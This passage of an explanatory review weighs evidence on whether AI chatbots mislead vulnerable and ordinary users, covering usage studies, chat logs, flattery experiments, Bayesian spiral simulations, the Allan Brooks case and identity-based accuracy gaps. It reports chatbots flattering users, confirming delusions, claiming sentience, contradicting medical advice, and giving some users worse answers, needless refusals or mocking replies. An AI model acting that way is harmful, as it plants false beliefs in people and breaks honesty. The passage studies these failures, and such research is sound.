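The researchers also looked for signs that the potential for harm had led to actual harm. A user might thank Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy and then cut off contact with a relative, or send a message Claude had written and immediately regret it. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. That is a tenth of the 7,200 with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Signs of a regretted or uncharacteristic action appeared in 0.018%. The researchers treat these figures as minimums, but they had only a handful of known examples to check this part of their method against.

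These signs also became more common as vulnerability increased, but they were most strongly linked to authority projection and attachment. A distressed person who treats the assistant as one opinion among several may therefore be in less danger than someone who is coping well but sees it as an authority. This would fit Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which people who trusted AI more were much more likely to adopt its wrong answers.

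The evidence on authority projection is limited, though. Opus rated it moderate or severe in only 539 conversations, while vulnerability was about 58 times as common. Many of the 539 were also mislabelled. In the second most common type, users made the AI call them "Master" rather than submitting to it.

Users are poor judges of this kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Someone who has come to believe in a plot against them, for example, is likely to be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it. The share fell below average only when users had acted in ways they seemed to regret.

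### Is vulnerability the cause?

The link between vulnerability and distortion comes partly from how the scales are defined. A conversation counts as severe reality distortion if the AI confirms a delusional belief, and a user with a delusional belief will usually count as vulnerable. The same model also produced both ratings from the same transcript. The strong link with authority projection has a similar weakness. The researchers give "I only trust your ethical guidance" as an example of severe value judgement distortion, but it would illustrate authority projection almost as well.

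The conversation topic could also explain some of the link. People in crisis talk about partners, illness and family, and conversations on those subjects have high rates of disempowerment potential anyway. Conversation length may also matter. Many of the severe conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, which gives a user more time to mention a bereavement and an assistant more time to say something false.

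Sometimes the false belief may come first and cause the distress. A woman whose assistant wrongly persuades her that her husband is a manipulator may leave him and be in crisis by the end of the same conversation.

The true link could be stronger than it appears because some vulnerable users are misclassified. For example, a depressed man who asks about his pension without mentioning his mood is counted as stable. If people like him are easier to mislead, including them raises the stable group's rate of being misled and makes the gap between the groups look smaller.

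A fairer test would use separate raters. One would judge vulnerability using only the messages the user sent before the assistant first replied. The other would check the assistant's claims without knowing anything about the user. The researchers would then compare conversations of similar length on the same topic. They would also need to know whether the assistant behaved the same way towards vulnerable users as towards others, since there is some evidence that models make more errors when a user sounds sad.

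### High risk, few cases

Even if vulnerability does make people easier to mislead, most misled users may not be vulnerable. Suppose that 1 conversation in 300 involves a vulnerable user, and that an assistant misleads vulnerable users in 20% of their conversations and everyone else in 1.5%. Apart from the 1 in 300, these rates are invented. In 300,000 conversations, the results would be as follows:

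| | Vulnerable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 299,000 |
| Risk per conversation | 20% | 1.5% |
| Conversations that mislead | 200 | 4,485 |
| Share of all misleading conversations | 4.3% | 95.7% |

Vulnerable users run about 13 times the risk but account for about 4% of the cases. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that involve vulnerable users, *v* is their risk and *u* is everyone else's:

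share of cases = *pv* / (*pv* + (1 − *p*)*u*)

At these risk levels, vulnerable users would account for half of all cases only if they took part in about 7% of conversations.

The answer depends on the definition of vulnerability. If it includes everyone whom Sharma and colleagues rated moderately vulnerable, *p* rises to 1 in 48. If everyone in this larger group ran the same 20% risk, the group's share of cases would rise to 22%. The moderately vulnerable probably run a lower risk, so the share would be below 22%.

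In Anthropic's study, relationship conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential nearly seven times as often as business and finance conversations (8% against about 1.2%), but they could have produced either more cases in total or fewer. Business and finance came up in about 26% of conversations, so its cases made up roughly 0.3% of all conversations. Relationship conversations would have to be about 4% of the total to produce as many, and Anthropic reports only that their share was below 8%.

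Risk per conversation also differs from risk per person. If each conversation carries the same independent risk, a vulnerable user who has five conversations in a week has a 67% chance that at least one misleads them:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

For another user with five conversations, the chance is about 7%. Someone in crisis may well have many more than five. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations without tracking individual people, so one person who came back thirty times during a bad week could appear in their figures as thirty vulnerable conversations.

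Anyone looking after a person in crisis needs to know that person's risk, and the other 95.7% of cases are irrelevant to that. The share of cases matters more to someone trying to reduce the total number of people misled. Neither number measures severity, because a false belief about a laptop warranty counts the same as a false belief that one's family are spies.

### How many people in crisis use ChatGPT?

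OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people fall into more than one group. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for the same month, which would mean about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

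These are counts of people who may be unwell, and many of them would be unwell even if they had never used ChatGPT. Like the severe ratings for Claude, the counts may also include many false alarms. OpenAI compares its method to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. Suppose that 0.02% of users had signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software found all of them but wrongly flagged another 0.05% of users. It would report 0.07%, and five of every seven people it flagged would be false alarms.

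Whether an assistant misleads these people depends on its replies as well as their state of mind, and replies can change quickly. OpenAI tested models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Its October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the August version failed distressed users less often in ordinary use than in the test. The company also set its own standard for acceptable replies, and the clinicians who rated replies for it agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, if the improvement is even half as large as reported, a vulnerable person met far fewer misleading answers in November than in September.

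### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-5. Some participants answered a survey, others came through a support group, and several had already appeared in news stories. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

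The researchers used a model to label each message for 28 behaviours. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 judgements. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient. It made such claims in 18 of the 19 logs, and all 19 users came to treat it as sentient.

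In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to talk about love.

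But we can't tell from these logs whether vulnerable people are misled more often than others. Moore and colleagues included only logs with signs of delusion, so all 19 users had shown such signs. They had no comparison group of ordinary users, whose chatbots may flatter them nearly as much. Only four participants gave their age and sex, and the study has little information about who was ill or isolated beforehand. Some delusional spirals have involved people with no known mental illness.

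Newer models still show behaviours associated with delusional spirals. *DelusionEval* (August 2026) tested current chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the logs of 18 people who reported such spirals, and checked the replies for 16 of these behaviours. The test is deliberately hard, since each history contains replies from an earlier model that had often already encouraged the user. A new model has to change the course of a conversation that it might never have let go so far. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model handles a spiral in progress than of how often one would begin.

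### Psychiatric records

Danish researchers searched psychiatric patients' electronic health records for mentions of chatbots and found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Two researchers read the notes and judged that 38 of the patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

The 38 patients make up 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot, but less than 0.1% of the nearly 54,000 whose records the researchers screened, a total given by Healthcare in Europe. The first figure is probably too high as an estimate of risk, because a psychiatrist has more reason to write about a chatbot when it seems to have caused trouble. The second is probably too low, because many of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot, and staff may never have asked those who did about it.

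Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, believes the recorded cases are only a small part of the problem, though he grants that some of the recent increase in such notes is probably due to greater awareness among staff. He says in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This warning is a sensible precaution, because a worsening delusion can do great damage. But it still lacks a comparison between patients who use chatbots and similar patients who don't, which a claim about relative risk would need.

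### Which came first?

Illness can also lead people to chatbots. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little, and instead of a few hours of games and social media, he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. By this account the delusions came before the heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot is unlikely to have started them, though it may have helped sustain them.

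Substance use can be a third factor. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A drug or other substance had brought on the episode. Excerpts from his conversations suggest that a chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors' advice.

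Reverse causation is a strong objection to the claim that chatbots make people ill, but a much weaker one to the claim that ill people are easier to mislead. In the second case the substance explains the mania, but the chatbot still contradicted medical advice, which could have harmed the man whatever had made him ill. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose what they call a provisional mechanism of this kind, in which an existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's flattery and errors.

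However, only the change in a person's beliefs counts as harm from the assistant. Many of the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues were already wrong before they saw the AI's wrong answer, just as a man may already believe in a secret mission before he talks to a chatbot. The chatbot harmed him only if it made him more certain or led him to refuse treatment he would otherwise have accepted, which a case report can rarely establish. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, therefore concludes that the evidence does not yet establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

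Researchers would have to follow people over time to find out more. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, describes users who drift towards delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks. They may first lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively and withdraw from other people. Each of these changes could be an early symptom of an illness that would have developed anyway, or one of the ways the chatbot helped to cause the illness. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations individually, so they could not have seen such a drift.

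A randomised trial is the best protection against reverse causation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. But its four main outcomes were psychosocial, including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None measured false beliefs, and a lonely person can depend heavily on an assistant whose answers are all correct. To determine whether distressed users are misled more often, a trial could measure distress at the start, give distressed and untroubled participants the same mixture of right and wrong answers, and test what they believed several weeks later.

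## Can flattery mislead people who are neither naive nor distressed?

Several teams have run randomised experiments on flattery with ordinary adults, recruited online without selecting for illness or distress. They chose topics on which most people already have a view, such as gun control or a quarrel with a partner. On average, a flattering assistant left participants surer of themselves. It is much less clear whether the flattery affected some kinds of people more than others.

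### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often assistants side with the user. They gave 11 language models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with advice from newspaper columnists and Reddit users. They report that the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more than people did, which is a difference in percentage points. The counts in their 2025 preprint give an average of 87% for the models and 39% for people, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often. But these rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's actions, which made up 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model.

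The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because the researchers allowed only two answers, and a model choosing at random would have sided with the writer about half the time. The figure would be more informative if we also knew how often the models sided with writers whom readers thought were right.

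The three experiments on people are more informative. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a Reddit dilemma in which readers had blamed the person who posted it. In one dilemma, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's home, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

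| What participants did | Participants | How much more "in the right" the flattered group felt (scale of 1 to 7) | How much less willing they were to repair the relationship (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Read a reply that supposedly came from a person or from an AI | 801 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Discussed their own conflict in a live chat | 800 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

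The live chat is closest to ordinary use, and it had the smallest effects. Its 1.04-point gap in how much people felt in the right is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, judging by the confidence interval. In a random pair with one person from each group, the flattered person would feel more in the right roughly 67 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The effect on willingness to repair the relationship was weaker, at about 57 in 100.

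In the live chat, nobody knows who was at fault, so people who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken. But people were assigned to the assistants at random, so the two groups should have been about equally to blame. Since their average ratings differ by a full point, at least one group must have misjudged its own conduct.

It is hard to say which group accounts for the gap, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral assistant. Some of the gap may come from people who felt worse about themselves after an assistant condemned them on principle. The researchers explain that they left out a neutral assistant because readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet endorsement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes later studies that do include a neutral assistant, which presents several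 perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

The live chat also bears on the claim about experienced people, because it suggests that first-hand knowledge of the facts was not enough to protect participants. Each knew far more about the quarrel than the assistant, which had just heard one side of it, but the assistant's verdict still seems to have influenced them.

### Which traits changed the effect?

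Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to flattery, not only people who are already vulnerable. They recorded participants' age, gender, race, personality, attitudes to AI and use of AI, and how many AI models they had heard of. Some of these traits were related to participants' answers. In the live chat, for example, willingness to repair the relationship varied with age and agreeableness. But controlling for these traits hardly changed the estimated effect of flattery.

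The researchers tested whether flattery affected some people more than others. In the first experiment with imagined dilemmas, flattery did more to convince people who liked AI that they were in the right (q = 0.002, where q is a p-value adjusted for the number of tests). They found no reliable sign of this in the live chat (q = 0.83). After adjustment, no other trait significantly changed flattery's effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

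This is good evidence that flattery works on ordinary people, but weak evidence that it works equally well on all of them. A study needs many more people to compare the effect in two groups than to detect it overall. If flattery had raised people's sense of being right by 1.2 points in one half of the live-chat sample and by 0.8 in the other, the experiment, with 800 people, would more likely than not have missed the difference. The researchers also did not measure distress, mental illness or confidence in one's own judgement. The closest thing they measured was neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry. The results could therefore look much the same even if flattery affected people in a crisis twice as strongly as everyone else.

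In the experiment that varied the supposed source, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. Shaw and Nave found a similar link between trusting AI and accepting its errors. But participants may have called the adviser objective because they had already accepted its verdict, which gave them a reason to see it as fair.

General wariness of AI did not visibly protect participants from flattery. They trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but the flattery affected their judgement about as much either way. Everyone in this study had to read the reply, whereas in Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who distrusted AI could choose not to use it.

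Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants called the flattering and the disapproving assistant objective at the same rate, and suggests that they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. But each live-chat participant used only one assistant, and the researchers had fixed the verdict of both in advance, so the disapproving one was no more objective than the flattering one. The equal ratings suggest that people were poor at noticing a fixed verdict of either kind.

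People also said they were about 13% more likely to return to the flattering assistant. If they do, flattery increases their exposure to being misled as well as their confidence.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that people notice bias more easily when an assistant disagrees with them. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

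*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm some participants' views on gun control and to question others'. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their opinion of gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. A second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and a third used models from three companies.

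Flattering chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. Both kinds of chatbot changed people's opinions, so disapproval probably also contributed to the gaps that Cheng and colleagues found. People who had talked to a flattering chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

There is no agreed right answer on gun control, so a more extreme opinion is not in itself an error. The extra certainty is easier to call epistemic harm. The chatbot was instructed to affirm whatever the person believed, so supporters and opponents of gun control could both become more certain, even though the evidence can't have favoured both. The researchers recruited fairly balanced numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so one party's supporters probably didn't produce the whole effect.

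### How agreement passes for evidence

People can grow too sure of themselves in this way without reasoning badly. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose a user has an idea for a new battery and puts the odds that it works at 1 to 100. He describes the idea to an assistant, which agrees with it. He assumes the assistant is twice as likely to agree with a good idea as with a bad one, so he doubles his odds. He asks about another aspect of the idea, the assistant agrees again, and he doubles his odds again.

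| Times the assistant has agreed | His odds | His belief that the idea works | What he should believe if the assistant always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8 to 100 | 7% | 1% |
| 5 | 32 to 100 | 24% | 1% |
| 7 | 128 to 100 | 56% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 100 | 91% | 1% |

His arithmetic is correct, but he is wrong to assume that each agreement doubles the odds. An assistant that agrees with everything endorses 100% of both good and bad ideas, so the true factor is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and ten agreements leave the odds unchanged. If an assistant endorses 99% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones, each endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.1, so ten independent endorsements should raise his belief from 1% to about 2.5%.

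A second error is to count repeated agreement as further evidence. Even if an assistant's agreement is informative the first time, asking the same question again adds almost no evidence, because whatever led it to agree once will probably lead it to agree again.

Domain expertise, in this case knowledge of batteries, affects the starting odds in this calculation. A chemist who starts at 1 to 10,000 and makes the same mistake about the assistant ends up at only 9%. But expertise doesn't help if she starts with a mistaken hunch. If she already considers a false idea as likely as not, three agreements take her to 89%. AI literacy, in this case knowing how readily assistants agree, affects the factor that multiplies the odds, so it can protect both users, whatever they know about chemistry.

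### Praise and selected facts

An assistant can have this effect without praising anyone, by picking examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, gives a mathematical account of why this misleads a careful reasoner. Suppose the evidence so far leads 30 people in 100 to propose rule A and the other 70 to propose rule B. The assistant then gives each person examples generated from their own rule. Average belief stays at 30% for rule A and 70% for rule B, because the examples carry no information about which rule is true. But each person takes the examples as independent support and becomes increasingly sure of the rule they proposed.

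Batista and Griffiths tested this by giving 557 people a version of a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". Participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. Each participant made three guesses.

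| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence from first guess to last |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Every sequence obeyed the true rule, so the assistant could mislead people without saying anything false. If someone guessed "increasing by two", it might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits that guess. An assistant with no special instructions had much the same effect as one the researchers told to confirm people's guesses.

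In a fifth group, the researchers told the AI to validate participants enthusiastically but let it choose the sequences. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise didn't visibly worsen the results. This fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which separated the effects of facts and validation. The increase in certainty and extremity came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A user who watches for compliments may therefore be guarding against the less harmful part of sycophancy.

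The comparison with random sequences may make the ordinary assistant look worse than it is. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, and people who do this puzzle alone also tend to test only examples that fit their guess. The results show that GPT-5.1 was a worse source of evidence than a random list, but not that people would have done better without it. The task was also short and had little at stake, with the median participant finishing the whole study in 5.4 minutes for $1.10.

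### An ideal reasoner with a flattering assistant

Three guesses are too few for a delusional spiral. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds between a chatbot and a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In the simulations it is true, and she starts out undecided at 50%. Each round has four steps:

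1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two reports. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot tells her about one report. An impartial chatbot picks at random and describes it truthfully. A flattering one gives whichever answer best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
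4. She updates her belief.

The chatbot flatters in some fraction of rounds and is impartial in the rest. The researchers varied this fraction from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so she reaches 99% once she has heard 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

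Flattery makes spiraling more likely because the user's opinion in one round affects the report she gets, which affects her opinion in the next. A user who doesn't know the chatbot may flatter her spirals significantly more often even if it does so in only a tenth of rounds. If it flatters her in every round, she spirals half the time, because nothing she hears depends on the truth and her early remarks determine which belief she ends up with. A chatbot that invents reports at random, regardless of her opinion, also causes spirals, but fewer.

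Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues that 50% to 70% of leading models' responses are flattering. That figure probably overstates the danger, because Batista and Griffiths report that the same research found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a switch from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent reports reduces the number of spirals but does not eliminate them. Suppose the user says vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would give her a misleading report 40% of the time. A flattering chatbot that cannot invent reports can still give her a misleading one whenever at least one of its two reports is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With ten reports to choose from, it could do so over 99% of the time. Real assistants can draw on far more than ten facts about most subjects, so a rule against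 false statements may protect people less than the simulation suggests.

### What happens when the user knows

In another set of simulations, the user knows that the chatbot may flatter her and how it would do so, but not how often. She estimates this from its replies as she judges whether the claim is true, and she spirals much less often. If the chatbot can invent reports and flatters most of the time, she notices that its reports follow her opinions and stops learning from it, so her confidence in the claim tends to stay near 50%. Such a chatbot is most dangerous to her when it flatters only some of the time, because enough of its reports are honest to keep her listening. When it flatters in 10% to 50% of rounds, she spirals significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A flatterer limited to true reports misleads her more effectively, and her risk keeps rising the more often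 it flatters. This is probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of flattery than invented ones.

The remaining risk is small, however. An ideal reasoner who correctly understands how the chatbot behaves can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 100, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is small in some cases, but argue that a small increase still matters when a billion people use these systems.

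### From ideal users to real ones

In the model, users don't have to be lazy, irrational or ill to be drawn into a false belief. They only need to misjudge how their source selects what it tells them.

Chandra and colleagues also say that real people can resist being misled no better than the ideal user can. That holds only for people who trust the chatbot as the ideal user does. If the ideal user doesn't know that chatbots flatter, she reasons perfectly but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. A stubborn person who ignores the chatbot reasons less well but is safer. The ideal user also has no other source of information, whereas a real person with doubts about a vaccine can ask her doctor or lose interest in the question.

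Real people may be easier to mislead than the ideal user in other ways. The ideal user voices a belief in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, so she would hardly ever mention a theory she considered 1% likely, and the chatbot would have little chance to encourage it. Real people bring up unlikely ideas because they find them exciting. They may also recognise flattery and not mind it. Chandra and colleagues quote a participant in earlier research who described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

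For these reasons, we can't use the model to estimate how often real users spiral, or whether experts do so more often than novices. The starting belief of 50% also fits an open question better than the outlandish beliefs described in news reports. The researchers found that a user who starts out closer to the truth spirals less often, although flattery still raises her risk.

### Allan Brooks

The best-known case of a delusional spiral in someone with no reported psychiatric history is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had run his own recruiting business. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, says it began on 6 May 2025, when Brooks was at home with his eight-year-old son. He had used ChatGPT for years and thought of it as an improved search engine, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. In this conversation, it told him that his ideas about numbers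 changing over time amounted to a new mathematical framework that might be worth money. Five days in, he named the chatbot Lawrence.

Futurism reports that Brooks asked the chatbot more than 50 times for its honest opinion of his ideas. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." He was trying to check the claim with its own source. If he had treated each of 50 reassurances as doubling the odds that he was right, he would have gone from one in a trillion to near certainty. Chat transcripts show that he came to suspect flattery, as Chandra and colleagues note, but continued anyway.

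Nolan (2025), in the Chinese edition of *Fortune*, reports that the exchange ran to a million words and 300 hours over about three weeks. Brooks came to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger and that its fate depended on him. Google's Gemini helped him out of the delusion. After that, he confronted ChatGPT, which replied that none of it was real. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards and is now in therapy. He is suing OpenAI.

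Brooks's case is good evidence that a spiral can begin in someone with no known mental illness. He may still have been vulnerable, and he later feared that he had an undiagnosed disorder. He also spent 300 hours in three weeks talking to the chatbot, about 14 hours a day, so even if he was well at the start, he was probably not in an ordinary state of mind by the end. His case doesn't show an expert being misled in his own field, since his business was recruiting and the theory was mathematical.

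Cases like this can't show how common the problem is. The Human Line Project, which collects them, had documented almost 300 by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, but nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and dismissed them. Cases also become known partly through publicity. Michigan Public describes a man named James who was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks and recognised his own situation.

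Even in a complete list of spirals, people with no psychiatric history could make up most of the cases because they are most of the population. Each of them could still have a much lower risk than someone with such a history.

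## Do assistants give some users worse answers than others?

In the flattery experiments, the researchers chose what kind of replies each participant received, but in ordinary use two people can ask the same question and get different answers. The person who gets the worse answer is more likely to be misled, even if both read carefully. The model may adjust its answer to who seems to be asking, or one person may tell it less about the problem. Its training may also have favoured pleasing answers, which harm some people more than others.

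### Answers that depend on who is asking

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta, answer multiple-choice questions differently when a short biography of the user comes first. The biographies varied the user's education, level of English and country of origin. The questions included 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from a set of science exam questions.

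On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than when the models saw no user biography. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy fell clearly for less educated users, while GPT-4's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Country of origin mattered less. Claude did worse for highly educated Iranians, but GPT-4 and Llama answered about equally well for highly educated people from the United States, Iran and China.

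Lower accuracy doesn't always mean more misleading answers, because the researchers counted refusals as failures, and a refusal doesn't give anyone a false belief. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than others, so their lower scores on TruthfulQA must reflect wrong answers.

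A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested are from 2024 or earlier.

### Do newer models still do it?

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers put self-descriptions before factual questions and told the models to act as objective question-answering assistants. One self-description was of a casual Wikipedia reader who never checks sources. The table gives the percentage of right answers from an older and a newer Claude model on TriviaQA, which tests fairly easy general knowledge, and SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts.

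| How the user described themselves | Claude 3 Sonnet, TriviaQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TriviaQA | Claude 3 Sonnet, SimpleQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 87.6 | 92.8 | 12.2 | 31.5 |
| Credulous | 49.4 | 92.3 | 1.7 | 14.5 |
| Sceptical | 78.3 | 91.2 | 4.7 | 16.0 |
| Lowest reading level | 84.4 | 92.5 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| Beginner in the subject | 86.2 | 92.8 | 10.4 | 30.3 |
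| Senior expert in the subject | 84.2 | 92.9 | 8.4 | 27.7 |

The older model did far worse on easy questions when the user seemed credulous, while the newer one hardly changed. On obscure facts, the newer model lost more than half its accuracy with credulous users, but it lost almost as much with sceptical ones. It therefore seems more likely that irrelevant information distracted the model than that it was singling out credulous users for worse answers. Beginners also got no worse answers than senior experts on either set. On a third set of questions, about expert-level science, the older model scored higher for experts than for beginners (37.8% against 33.0%).

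Many of the failures were again non-answers. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a randomly chosen user description changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, the model replied that it didn't know the answer to a question it could answer without the description. When a user introduced as a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied that the question seemed unrelated to the user's background.

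The newest models in the study were Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. On questions about medical research, a random self-description lowered Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1's by 3.3. But the researchers tested the credulous, low-reading-level and beginner descriptions only on Claude models from 2024, so the study can't show whether models from 2025 or 2026 treat such users worse.

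Other recent work suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that how often users get needless refusals varies with their stated race, gender and religion, but depends more on which model they use. Newer model families generally refused less, but newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more than older ones. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that stating an identity changed how accurately Llama 3.3-70B answered but did not distort the facts stored inside the model. If so, developers could fix much of the problem as that paper proposes, by having the model work out its answer without the irrelevant personal details.

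Few people begin a question with their biography, so these tests may not reflect normal conversations. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) comes closer to them by building its prompts from real users' conversations. But some of those users may have stated their identity, and the study doesn't separate them from users whose wording hinted at it.

The claim that assistants give less educated people worse answers was well supported for some 2024 models but is still largely untested for the leading models of 2026.

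### Fluency and language

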